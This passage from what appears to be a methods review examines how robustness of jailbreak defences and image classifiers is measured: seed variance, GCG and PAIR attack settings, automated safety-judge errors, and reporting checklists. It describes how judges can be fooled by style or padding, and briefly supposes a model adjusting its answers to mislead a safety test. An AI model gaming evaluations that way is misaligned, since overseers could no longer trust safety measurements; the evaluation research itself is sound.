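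As with certified training, researchers should compare whole trade-off curves. They could vary the weight on ordinary conversations for R2D2 and CAT, and the balance between the penalties on harmful and ordinary text for circuit breakers. They should use the same starting model, examples and number of tuning trials for every method, and measure all results with the same chat template and system message. They can then compare attack success rates at the point where each model answers, say, 97% of harmless requests. Scores on MT-Bench or a similar test, run inside the template, should also stay level, because a model can answer every harmless request but give poor answers.

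A comparison also has to use the same measure of attack success throughout. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that the ranking of models depends on how success is measured.

### Fine-tuning seeds

None of the comparisons with R2D2 reports the spread across training seeds. Xhonneux and colleagues state that repeated runs would have been too expensive, "in particular the evaluations". Evaluation does take much longer than training. Five training runs with circuit breakers take less than two hours on one A100, while attacking five models with GCG on 40 requests each takes about 67 hours. Using the 320 text requests in HarmBench's full test set would take more than 500 hours. Evaluation also takes much longer than training when the training is certified.

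The little available evidence suggests that seeds can matter far more for language models than for image classifiers. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, the three harmfulness scores of RepNoise, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, have a standard deviation of about 15 points, compared with about 0.2 for PGD training on CIFAR-10. At that spread, detecting a 10-point difference between RepNoise and a method whose scores don't vary between seeds would take about 18 runs of each. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and these scores come from models that an attacker has trained further, which adds randomness that a jailbreak test doesn't have, so the seed variance of R2D2, CAT and circuit breakers could be much smaller.

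Until someone measures the variance between seeds, small differences between single runs are weak evidence that one method is more robust than another. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO using one attack step instead of ten, GCG's success rate was 7.5% instead of 17.5%. That difference is 4 requests out of 40, and a new seed for either model might reverse it. Xhonneux and colleagues call the two versions comparable.

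Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the randomness from testing either. Software usually generates answers to several prompts at once to save time, which can cause small numerical differences that change the text even when the model always picks its most likely token. *AdversariaLLM* compared answers generated this way by Llama 3.1 8B with answers generated one at a time. The first 256 tokens matched in only 19% of cases with common software, and in 71% with the toolbox's corrected version. A judge will still give many of the changed answers the same verdict, but researchers should test one model several times to learn how much its score varies before they attribute a difference in scores to training.

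To save compute, researchers could screen many seeds with a faster attack and run GCG on only a few. Limited embedding attacks are a candidate for the screening. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under such attacks and its loss under GCG, but their p-value implies that they tested only four models, all versions of Gemma. Schwinn and Geisler's results also show that an embedding attack can fail badly with the wrong optimiser, so researchers would need to check the screening attack on each training method.

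Results vary more between starting models than between seeds, and more seeds on one model wouldn't capture that difference. PAIR's success rate against models trained with CAT ranged from 0% to 77.5% across five starting models. If each method gets ten runs, two seeds on each of five models would be more informative about the method than ten seeds on Zephyr.

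## Prompt sets, attack settings and automated judges in language-model tests

Attack success rates depend on how researchers test the models, however many seeds and starting models they train. Researchers choose a set of harmful requests, run an attack for each one, generate responses, and use a judge, usually another language model, to decide which responses are harmful. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found noise or bias in every one of these steps.

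### The number and choice of prompts

Public sets of harmful requests usually contain 100 to 500 prompts. HarmBench has 400, StrongREJECT 313 and JailbreakBench 100. Researchers often use only part of a set to save computation, as Xhonneux and colleagues did when they used 40 requests.

An attack success rate of 10% on 100 prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/100} = 0.03$, or 3 points, by the formula used for image test sets. The exact 95% interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. The standard error rises to 4.7 points with 40 prompts and falls to 1.5 points with all of HarmBench.

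If two models have true attack success rates of 10% and 15%, researchers would need about 680 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming successes against the two models are unrelated. None of these sets contains that many. A paired test would need only about 150 prompts if every prompt that succeeds against the first model also succeeds against the second.

In 2024, OpenAI researchers reported that o1, a model trained to reason about safety rules before it answers, was better than its competitors at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues read from a chart that o1 answered 232 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 222. Two equally cautious models would differ by this much by chance about 12% of the time.

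Their test treats the two results as independent, although both models received the same prompts. If both models wrongly refused at least 13 of the same prompts, the difference would be significant in a paired test, but the published totals don't show whether they did. Beyer and colleagues still consider OpenAI's claim sound, because it also rests on larger internal prompt sets.

The choice of prompts is also a problem, and a larger set wouldn't fix it. Most current prompts are short, single-message requests in English. Some concern drugs that are legal in certain countries, so a model can "fail" because its developer allows the topic. Beyer and colleagues recommend using only content that nearly all developers forbid. The test then measures how easily an attacker can make a model break its rules, regardless of how strict those rules are.

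### Attack code and budget

If an attack fails because of a programming error, the model looks robust. Beyer and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 8B with GCG on 100 HarmBench prompts and varied details that papers often leave out. They counted an attack as successful if the judge flagged a response at any step of the search.

| Change from the reference setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (Meta's chat template, strict token filter, 16-bit weights) | 77% |
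| Hugging Face's default chat template | 85% |
| Token filter from a widely used GCG program | 78% |
| Filter that also allows unusual characters | 73% |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

The 30-point drop without a system message is far too large to be chance. The other differences are less certain, because each rate has a standard error of about 4 points. When the chat template stays the same, the rate is 6 points lower with compressed weights. Beyer and colleagues report a 14-point drop, but that comparison also changes the template.

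Mishandling a single invisible token can matter even more. Llama 2 begins each reply with a blank token. GCG broke the model on 91% of prompts when the attack code accounted for this token, and on 63% when it did not. *AdversariaLLM*, which presents a toolbox Beyer also worked on, reports that fixing this and similar errors improved the attacker's results by up to 28%.

Other errors exaggerate an attack's success. Some token sequences that GCG tries don't correspond to any text a user could type. In 3,000 GCG runs, the usual check rejected 54.7% of candidate prompts as impossible, while the toolbox's stricter check rejected 56.4%. The average difference is small, but the two checks differed in 94% of the runs, and in some runs up to 15% of the candidates that passed the usual check were impossible.

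These errors affect some models more than others, so they can change a ranking. Batched generation, for example, can change a model's answers. *AdversariaLLM* reports that with common software, Phi-3-mini's batched answers matched its unbatched ones for the first 54.5 tokens on average, while R2D2's matched for only 0.45. With the toolbox's own version of batched generation, R2D2's average rose to 110 tokens and Phi-3-mini's fell slightly, to 45.6. A batched test with the common software may therefore judge R2D2 on text it would not produce when answering one prompt at a time.

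Many attacks also try to make the model begin its answer with a fixed phrase from the prompt set. Beyer and colleagues measured how likely various models were to begin their reply to one harmless request with such a phrase. Models trained with CAT or circuit breakers were extremely unlikely to do so, probably because their training data contained similar phrases. An attack that depends on the phrase would be less likely to succeed against such a model, even if the model could easily be led to comply in other words. This may also help explain why R2D2 resists GCG much better than it resists PAIR, which relies less on the phrase.

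An attack's success rate also depends on how much computation it uses. With default settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes per prompt, while PAIR needs at most about 60,000, plus judging. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or at the same success rate. A comparison of defences should use the same attack budget for every model. *AdversariaLLM* records queries, time and FLOPs, and by default it evaluates the attack at every step, so researchers can see whether a defence stops the attack or only delays it.

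### Response length and repeated sampling

Researchers also have to decide how much of each response to judge. Some cut responses off after a fixed number of tokens. A model can start to comply and then refuse, or start with warnings and then give harmful details, so the cut-off can change the verdict in either direction. There is no common standard, even though Mazeika and colleagues showed that response length affects attack success rates. Beyer and colleagues recommend judging the whole response, since that is what a user would see.

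Most tests let the model pick its most likely token at every step, which gives one fixed answer per prompt. Real chatbots choose tokens partly at random, so an attacker can ask again. If a model gives a harmful response with probability $q$ on each independent try, the chance of at least one in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If each independent try succeeds with probability $q = 1\%$, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 63%. A model that looks almost perfectly safe in a test with one response per prompt could therefore fail most of the time against an attacker who can try repeatedly.

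The same formula applies to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. If researchers judged one response at each of GCG's 250 steps and counted the attack as successful if any response was flagged, the measured success rate would be 92%. The true inflation is probably smaller, because a judge's mistakes on similar answers tend to coincide, but it grows with every additional response.

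Beyer and colleagues want papers to distinguish between attacks tried once and attacks tried many times. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue more generally that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that can't be meaningfully compared.

### How judge errors can reverse a ranking

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its detection rate $d$ is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false-positive rate $f$ is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If a share $p$ of all responses is truly harmful, the judge correctly flags $pd$ and wrongly flags $(1-p)f$, so the measured attack success rate is

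$$a = p\,d + (1-p)\,f$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) use the same formula for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. The invented example below shows how the formula can reverse the result of a comparison.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 10% | 15% |
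| Judge's detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Harmful responses flagged, share of all | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Harmless responses flagged, share of all | 4.5% | 4.25% |
| Measured attack success rate | 13.5% | 13.25% |

Model B gives harmful responses 1.5 times as often as model A but appears slightly safer, with a measured rate of 13.25% compared with 13.5% for model A. Testing more prompts would not correct this, because it would only make those two estimates more precise.

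If the judge had the same error rates on both models, the measured gap would be the true gap multiplied by $d-f$. With a detection rate of 90% for both, the models would score 13.5% and 17.75%, so the gap would shrink from 5 points to 4.25 but the ranking would still be correct. The ranking can be wrong when the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on the other. Robust training can cause this by changing how a model writes. Beyer and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a judge wrongly flagged more responses from models with circuit breakers than from their baselines.

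Researchers who know the error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\hat p = \frac{a-f}{d-f}$$

For model A this gives $(0.135-0.05)/0.85 = 10\%$, and for model B $(0.1325-0.05)/0.55 = 15\%$. To estimate $d$ and $f$, people have to label some of the responses, which adds uncertainty. With $n$ prompts, $m_1$ labelled harmful responses and $m_0$ labelled harmless ones, Lee and colleagues give a variance whose square root is

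$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{d-f}\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{p^2 d(1-d)}{m_1}}$$

With 100 prompts and 200 labels per model, half of them for harmful responses, the standard error is 4.6 points for model A and 7.2 for model B, too large to reliably detect the true gap of 5 points. Even with unlimited prompts, the limited number of labels would leave a standard error of 4.3 points on the difference. Most of that error comes from the harmless responses, so researchers should devote more of their labels to those when attack success rates are low. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample first and then dividing the remaining labels in a roughly optimal way.

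### Judges and writing style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether a judge's error rates change with a response's style. They took 100 responses that people had labelled, half harmful and half harmless, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news and as stories. New human labels agreed with the old ones for at least 99% of the rewritten responses, so the rewriting had hardly changed which responses were harmful. The table compares the originals with the stories.

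| Judge | Detection rate, original → story | False-positive rate, original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 88% → 64% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 30% | 10% → 4% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 96% → 98% | 12% → 18% |
| WildGuard | 98% → 88% | 12% → 6% |

The HarmBench judge's false-negative rate, the share of harmful responses it misses, rose from 0.12 to 0.36. That is 12 more misses among 50 responses, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain. Bullet points changed the rate by only 0.02.

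The HarmBench judge's measured error rates could cause a larger reversal than the one in the invented example. Suppose model A has a true rate of 10% and writes in the original style, while model B has a true rate of 15% and writes in a storytelling style. By the formula, A would score 28.6% and B 21.5%. B's true rate would have to be about 29% for its score to match A's.

Length can mislead a judge as well. When Eiras and colleagues added harmless text to the responses, the HarmBench judge missed more of the harmful ones, up to 94% with the longest additions. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original responses, missed all the harmful ones after one such change. These additions were deliberate attacks on the judges, but a defence that makes a model wordier could have a similar but milder effect.

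Beyer and colleagues looked for such differences on a much larger scale, without human labels. They ran ten attacks on 25 models and scored all 5.27 million responses with both the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges. StrongREJECT gave lower success rates throughout, as expected from its stricter definition of a jailbreak. But the difference varied, with discrepancies of up to 25 points for particular attacks and up to 24 across models, even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. At least one judge must therefore score some models more leniently than others.

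Human labels revealed such a bias in the comparison between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When scored by an automated judge, o1 resisted 87.5% of StrongREJECT's jailbreaks and Claude resisted 78.9%, a highly significant difference. When people checked the results, the figures were 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judge had underestimated Claude's robustness by about 11 percentage points and o1's by less than 5.

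### An audit with 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges on responses that attacks produce. The researchers chose 100 HarmBench requests and ran five attacks, including GCG, PAIR and unaltered requests, on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The StrongREJECT judge screened all the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Scores of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the instructions wouldn't have worked. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for the rest. They checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

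The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but swaps their percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. The counts must be right, because the paper also states that each higher level on the scale has fewer responses than the one below. So of the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, people judged only 22% harmful.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On unaltered requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Changing the threshold at which a judge calls a response harmful wouldn't fix this low accuracy. For example, the chance that JailJudge scored a harmful Llama response higher than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%,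 depending on the attack.

These near-chance figures apply only to the responses that passed the screening, which are harder to judge than most. The screening removed nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and one judge had already misclassified the harmless responses that remained. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 100 of 1,000 responses, and a second judge is right on 55 of those and on 98% of the others. The second judge's overall accuracy would be 94%, which is compatible with the high agreement that earlier validation studies found. Poor accuracy on the flagged responses still matters because they determine the attack success rate.

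The audit multiplies each attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. In one example, Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. However, the correction omits harmful responses that the judge missed, and the audit can't estimate their number because nobody labelled the unflagged responses. In the invented example, the corrected rate would be 9.0% for both models, although their true rates are 10% and 15%.

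A better safeguard, also proposed in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, is to collect several flagged responses per request before counting the request as broken. If each flagged response had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, five would include at least one harmful response 71% of the time, and ten would 92% of the time. Using several judges helps less, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

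The paper also proposes two benchmarks:

- **ReliableBench** keeps the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. Average accuracy rises from 57% to 70% (a figure caption gives the starting value as 53%).
- **JudgeStressTest** contains 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges agreed with the human label. It is meant for testing new judges.

The accuracy would probably be lower than 70% on new data, because the researchers used the same labels to select the requests and to measure accuracy. ReliableBench also replaces one source of error with another, because with 41 prompts a success rate of 10% has a standard error of 4.7 points. It does not test how a model behaves on topics that are hard to judge.

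JudgeStressTest seems to capture difficulties that judges share. A judge's accuracy typically fell from 51–59% to 17–30% on responses that the other three judges all got wrong.

### The wording of the judge's instructions

When researchers use a general-purpose model as the judge, they have to write its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions with the same definition of harm and gave each to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged responses to HarmBench from six models, including itself. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. It ranked least safe under every version, but the middle of the ranking changed. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one wording (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower rate under another (15.0% against 16.8%).

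Most of this variation comes from HarmBench's 100 copyright requests, where the rate shifted by up to 39.6 points. In the other categories it shifted by at most 5.4 points, so a test without copyright requests would be much more stable. Zhang had no human labels and can't tell which wording is most accurate.

Giving judges a clearer definition of harm may not help either. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that conflicted with their built-in one.

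Standard errors that account only for the sampling of prompts leave out all this variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates that in the cases he studied they are 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that also include the choice of judge and wording. At those ratios, the standard error for a 10% rate on 100 prompts would be 6 to 10 points instead of 3.

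JudgeZoo, the companion package to *AdversariaLLM*, reproduces 13 published judges with their original settings and warns users who change them. This makes scores from different papers easier to compare, but a standard judge can still favour one model's style.

### Recommendations and the case against them

Beyer and colleagues recommend larger standard prompt sets, with a small fixed subset of each for quick experiments and the full set for main claims. They want researchers to document chat templates and weight formats, match attack budgets, sample several responses per prompt, and report over-refusal with every defence. They also recommend using more than one judge and checking about 100 responses by hand for any new attack or defence. Reviewers should reject papers that ignore these standards, because otherwise few researchers will do the extra work.

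Small prompt sets are enough when effects are large. The 50-point gap between R2D2 and the CAT-trained Zephyr under PAIR, for example, was clear with 40 requests. Detecting differences of a few points takes more prompts, even though larger sets would make already expensive research unaffordable for many university groups.

Another objection is that language is too ambiguous for a perfect judge, so the field can only keep improving the ones it has. Image generation advanced quickly even though its metrics often disagreed with human perception, but this is less reassuring for defences because attackers look for whatever a test has missed. AutoAttack exposed serious failures in image classifiers that weaker tests had missed. A more radical suggestion is to study models' internal workings, since a capable model might adjust its answers to mislead a test. This doesn't yet provide a way to rank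 defences.

Checking 100 responses by hand takes little time, but the result depends on which ones researchers check. If they check only flagged responses in the invented example, they will find about two-thirds harmful for both models and conclude that the judge is equally accurate for both. The difference is in the unflagged responses, of which 1.2% are harmful for model A and 6.9% for model B. A sample of 50 unflagged responses from each model would contain about one harmful response for A and three or four for B, so researchers would need nearly 200 from each to detect the difference reliably.

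## Reporting checklists and the evidence each claim needs

Beyer and colleagues' guidelines for language models have a predecessor in image classification. By 2019, researchers had broken most published defences against adversarial examples, usually because the original tests were weak. Carlini and colleagues responded with a checklist of the mistakes they had seen, including an item only if it would have exposed the flaw in several published evaluations.

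### A checklist about attacks

The checklist has 25 main items in three groups.

| Group | Items about attacks | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Severe flaws | adapt the attacks to the defence; run sanity tests; plot attack success against the perturbation limit; check that adapted attacks do best; describe all attacks and their settings | think instead of following the list mindlessly; state the threat model; release the network and code; report clean accuracy |
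| Common pitfalls | use varied attacks; include gradient-free ones; transfer attacks from a similar network; average over a defence's random choices; approximate steps that block gradients; check that attacks have converged; investigate their settings; test broader threat models | compare with earlier work |
| Special cases | try random noise; try attacks with and without a target label; remove components of the defence; validate new attacks on weak networks; combine attacks image by image | try to prove robustness; try data other than images |

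Several of these items can reveal a broken attack even if the tester doesn't know why it is failing. If doubling the number of attack steps lowers accuracy further, the original attack had not finished. Loosening the limit on perturbation size should lower accuracy, and removing the limit should reduce accuracy to 0%.

Combining attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does, gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 30 out of 100, and another breaks images 21 to 50. Accuracy is 70% under each attack alone, but only 50% of the images withstand both.

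No checklist item covers training seeds, baseline tuning or training budgets. The item on randomness covers defences that make random choices while classifying an image, and the items on settings cover the attack's settings.

The checklist's item on earlier work is the closest it comes to a rule about baselines. If later attacks have reduced a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, a new paper must compare against the 80% figure. This prevents researchers from overrating an old defence, but the checklist has no item to prevent them from underrating one by training it badly.

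Carlini and colleagues' checklist also includes removing the components that should provide robustness and attacking what remains. Unlike an ordinary ablation, this tests whether the remaining components obstruct the attack, which is probably the case if the stripped network still looks robust.

A paper could therefore satisfy the whole list and still contain the confound in the original comparison of PGD training and TRADES, because no item covers the epoch at which each run stopped. Zhang and colleagues released their TRADES network, and it held up under a 1,000-step attack, but neither fact would have revealed the confound.

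Carlini and colleagues call the checklist items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and note that the PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, among the strongest at the time, don't meet all of them. They also warn against following the list blindly, which is easy to do. For example, the appendix to a later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers the checklist point by point, sometimes in two words. Its entry on adaptive attacks lists two general-purpose attacks and one designed for the model, although Carlini and colleagues write that standard attacks with default settings aren't enough.

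Even a thorough test of a network settles only claims about that network. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents new attacks on thirteen defences. Most of the attacks are built around a better loss function. The paper adds that other versions of the defences' underlying techniques might still make networks more robust.

### General standards and tuning effort

Other checklists cover some of what this one leaves out. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has required authors to complete a reproducibility checklist since 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes its items, which include hyperparameter ranges, error bars and the variation in results. The *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, a language-processing conference, has similar items, such as the exact number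 of training and evaluation runs and the method of choosing hyperparameters. But neither it nor the related versions at other language-processing conferences include an item on whether the baseline had as many trials as the new method.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting tuning effort by plotting the expected best validation score against the number of settings tried. The calculation is the same as for the three weight decay values above. Researchers can estimate the probabilities from trials they have already run, so the curve requires no further training.

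One of their examples compares logistic regression, a simple classifier, with a convolutional network at grading the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression has the higher expected score for up to about ten trials, and the network is better after that. A paper that gave only the best of 50 trials, 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network, would not show that the better model depends on the number of trials.

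The curve can also reveal tuning that a paper leaves out. The expected score for BiDAF, a question-answering model, reached the published score only after 55 random trials, or about 18 days on one graphics card. Dodge and colleagues suspect that the model's developers combined good intuition with extensive tuning, neither of which is reported in the original paper.

If the method that scored higher also had more tuning trials, its lead could come from the method, the extra trials or both. Most papers on robust training have this problem, because researchers usually put more effort into their own method than into the baseline. When the higher-scoring method had fewer trials, giving it more would not change the result.

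The estimate needs care when there are few trials. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that it is biased, tends to be too low and gives poor confidence intervals, and derives an unbiased alternative. For example, if two trials score 50% and 52%, the best score is 52%, but the formula gives 51.5% because it allows for drawing the 50% trial twice.

This matters when the baseline is lightly tuned. If scores are normally distributed, an estimate of the best of five from only five trials is about a quarter of a standard deviation too low on average. If the new method had 50 trials, its estimate for the same budget would be nearly unbiased, so the curves would favour it even if both methods were equally good.

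### Whether checklists changed practice

Before the language-processing checklist existed, Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 conference by hand. Of these, 74% reported the best hyperparameters, but only 10% reported the number of trials, 10% the spread of scores and 8% the range searched, and none reported everything on Dodge and colleagues' list.

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, compared that survey with the checklist answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors reported eight of ten items more often than in 2018. The rates then hardly changed from one conference to the next, so any improvement seems to have happened early and then stopped.

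The comparison has a confound of its own, because the 2018 figures come from a hand check and the later ones from the authors' own answers. At NeurIPS in 2019, reviewers confirmed only 71.5% of the authors' claims to have provided code. If authors exaggerated equally in the language-processing submissions, the 45.9% that claimed to link to code would shrink to about 33%. The hand check had found 30%. (It covered published papers, and authors often add code after acceptance, so this may understate the progress.)

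The evidence for a change in code release is better. Pineau and colleagues report that fewer than half of the accepted papers at NeurIPS 2018 came with code. The share rose to about 75% the next year, when the conference announced that it expected code but would not require it. Released code helps others find confounds after publication. For example, Rice and colleagues found in the released TRADES code the point at which training stopped.

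The effect on statistical reporting is less encouraging. Authors answered that error bars were not applicable for 36% of NeurIPS 2019 submissions. Theory papers made up 9% of submissions, so they can explain only part of this. Pineau and colleagues conclude that they have no firm evidence that the programme improved paper quality.

### Two calls for narrower problems

In 2025, two position papers argued that language models had made reliable comparison even harder. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, give reasons at every stage:

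- **Definition.** Researchers disagree about what counts as harm, and even about what counts as an attack. A prompt that asks the model to repeat a harmful text will produce harmful text, but it reveals no interesting weakness.
- **Solution.** Attackers have to search through discrete text, and people still find worse failures than automatic attacks do. Developers of defences therefore lack a strong attack to train and test against.
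- **Evaluation.** Judges make mistakes that defences can share. In the extreme case, a developer could filter answers with the same judge that the benchmark uses, and the defence would appear perfectly safe.

They add that companies update their models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat a test on the same model.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* makes a similar diagnosis and proposes narrower tests. One checks whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which software can detect without a judge. In another, researchers train a model to hide a key unless the user enters a secret phrase. The phrase guarantees that a successful attack exists, and anyone can check whether the attacker obtained the key. The paper also recommends using open models, keeping different kinds of harm separate and building shared leaderboards.

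The hidden key would suit a comparison of training methods well. Researchers could start from one model, use each method to train a copy to protect the same key, and count successful attacks without any judge error. Since a successful attack is known to be possible, a success rate of zero would suggest that the attack tested is too weak, much as the failure of an unlimited attack does for image classifiers.

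The position paper itself raises the objection that narrow tests may miss real threats. Many models comply with a harmful request if it is put in the past tense or phrased politely, and people found these weaknesses without automated attacks. A method that protects a key better might give no protection against such rewording. The narrow test would support a claim about how well the method protects keys, but researchers would need other tests before extending that claim to jailbreaks.

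Rando and colleagues propose judging papers by their stated purpose. A paper about real-world security can be useful if it demonstrates a clear danger, even if it can't measure harm precisely. A paper that aims for scientific understanding should study a well-defined problem on which others can measure progress. They also report the opposing view that the field is harder only because it now deals with real systems rather than toy problems.

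### What each claim needs

The same idea of matching evidence to purpose applies to the three claims in a typical paper on robust training.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What can be left out |
|---|---|---|
| Model: this network is robust | the released network, a precise threat model and a strong test with attacks adapted to it | more seeds, tuned baselines |
| Method: this way of training is better | several seeds per method, equal tuning, matched data and training budgets, and the same strong test for both | an explanation of the gain |
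| Mechanism: it works for the stated reason | an ablation that changes only the part said to matter, with several seeds | a lead over every rival method |

In an invented example, a paper proposes a new training loss for CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained with this loss has 51.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.5% for PGD training with weight averaging, and both networks have the same clean accuracy. The researchers tried twelve settings for their own loss, with one run each, and reported the best. They trained the baseline once, with settings from an earlier paper. Their method also takes 30% more computation per run. They attribute the 0.6-point gain to an added term that penalises sharp changes in the loss around each image.

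To test the model claim, the researchers release the network and other people attack it. If attacks adapted to the new loss find no adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed, the claim of 51.1% robust accuracy stands, though it is still an upper bound. A lucky seed or a poor baseline doesn't affect this claim.

A paired count can strengthen the comparison of the two networks. If only the new network withstands the attack on 330 images and only the baseline does on 270, the split favors the new network. Equally robust networks would produce a split at least this uneven about 1.4% of the time. The new network is therefore probably better than that particular baseline, but the count doesn't show whether the loss, the tuning or the longer training made it better.

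The method claim requires more training. If all twelve settings were equally good and scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 points across seeds, the best of the twelve runs would exceed the mean by 0.33 points on average, so more than half the gain could come from choosing the highest score. The table shows what might happen as the researchers remove one problem after another. Each row keeps the earlier corrections, and from the second row on, each figure is the mean of five new runs.

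| Correction | New loss | PGD training | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | 51.1% | 50.5% | 0.6 |
| Five new seeds per method | 50.9% | 50.5% | 0.4 |
| Twelve settings tried for the baseline too | 50.9% | 50.7% | 0.2 |
| Up to 30% more training for the baseline | 50.9% | 50.8% | 0.1 |

With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the 95% interval extends about 0.3 points on either side of the gap between methods. After the second row, the result still looks like a real gain. After the last row, the true difference could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.4 points. The experiment rules out the published gain of 0.6 points but doesn't show that the loss is useless. Detecting a smaller gain would take more runs.

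If the two networks had differed in clean accuracy, the researchers would also have needed a trade-off curve for each method. At the rate in Gowal and colleagues' experiment, PGD training could gain about 0.6 points of robust accuracy by giving up 0.8 points of clean accuracy.

For the mechanism claim, the researchers set the added term's coefficient to zero and keep everything else, including the schedule and the weight averaging. If this version also averages 50.8%, there is hardly any gain left to explain. If it scores clearly lower than the full method, the term does contribute, but perhaps not for the stated reason. To test that reason, they could measure how sharply the loss changes around each image, then use a different technique to make the loss equally smooth. If smoothness is what helps, that technique should produce a similar gain.

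Removing one component at a time can also mislead when components depend on each other. For example, CutMix barely improved the best checkpoint until Rebuffi and colleagues combined it with weight averaging. Testing every combination of two components requires four versions of the method, one more than removing each component in turn.

### Cost to small groups

The strongest objection to these requirements is the computing time they take. In the invented case, the published version took thirteen runs. The full set takes 39: twelve tuning runs and five final runs for each of the two methods, plus five for the ablation. At the speeds in Pan and Yao's benchmark, that would increase the computing time on one graphics card from about 32 hours to four days. Most groups can manage this for a ResNet-18. But in Debenedetti and colleagues' work, a single run of WRN-70-16 took more than 16 days on four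 cards, so 39 runs would take over a year and a half. Requiring that many runs would restrict method claims to a few companies.

NeurIPS (2022) lets authors answer "no" to a checklist question if they give a good reason, such as the amount of computation that error bars would require. *Paper information checklist*, a more recent copy of the form, keeps this rule. The rule is fair to small groups as long as they also narrow their claims, because a good reason for running only one seed doesn't make its result more certain. The group can still publish a model claim, which needs only one network.

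Cheaper designs can also preserve much of the evidence for a method claim:

- Researchers can make the full comparison on a small network and train one large network to check that the method still works at that size. They should then limit the method claim to the small network.
- Groups can share baselines. If somebody publishes twenty tuned runs of PGD training, three runs of a new method are enough to estimate the gap as precisely as five runs of each would. The new runs must use the same code, data and attack.
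- Researchers can train two or three seeds first and abandon the comparison if the gain disappears. If they intend to add seeds until the gain becomes significant, they have to fix the stopping rule in advance, because repeated checking produces false positives.
- Publishing the scores of all tuning trials costs nothing and lets readers draw Dodge and colleagues' curve.

In language-model tests, evaluation often takes longer than training. The narrow tasks from the position paper would save further computation there because no judge has to read the answers.

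### Box-ticking and slower exploration

Checklists can become a formality. Magnusson and colleagues found that submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, except those with all "yes" answers, whose acceptance rate fell below the trend. They suspect that some of these authors simply ticked every box. Reviewers apparently judged the papers rather than the checklist answers.

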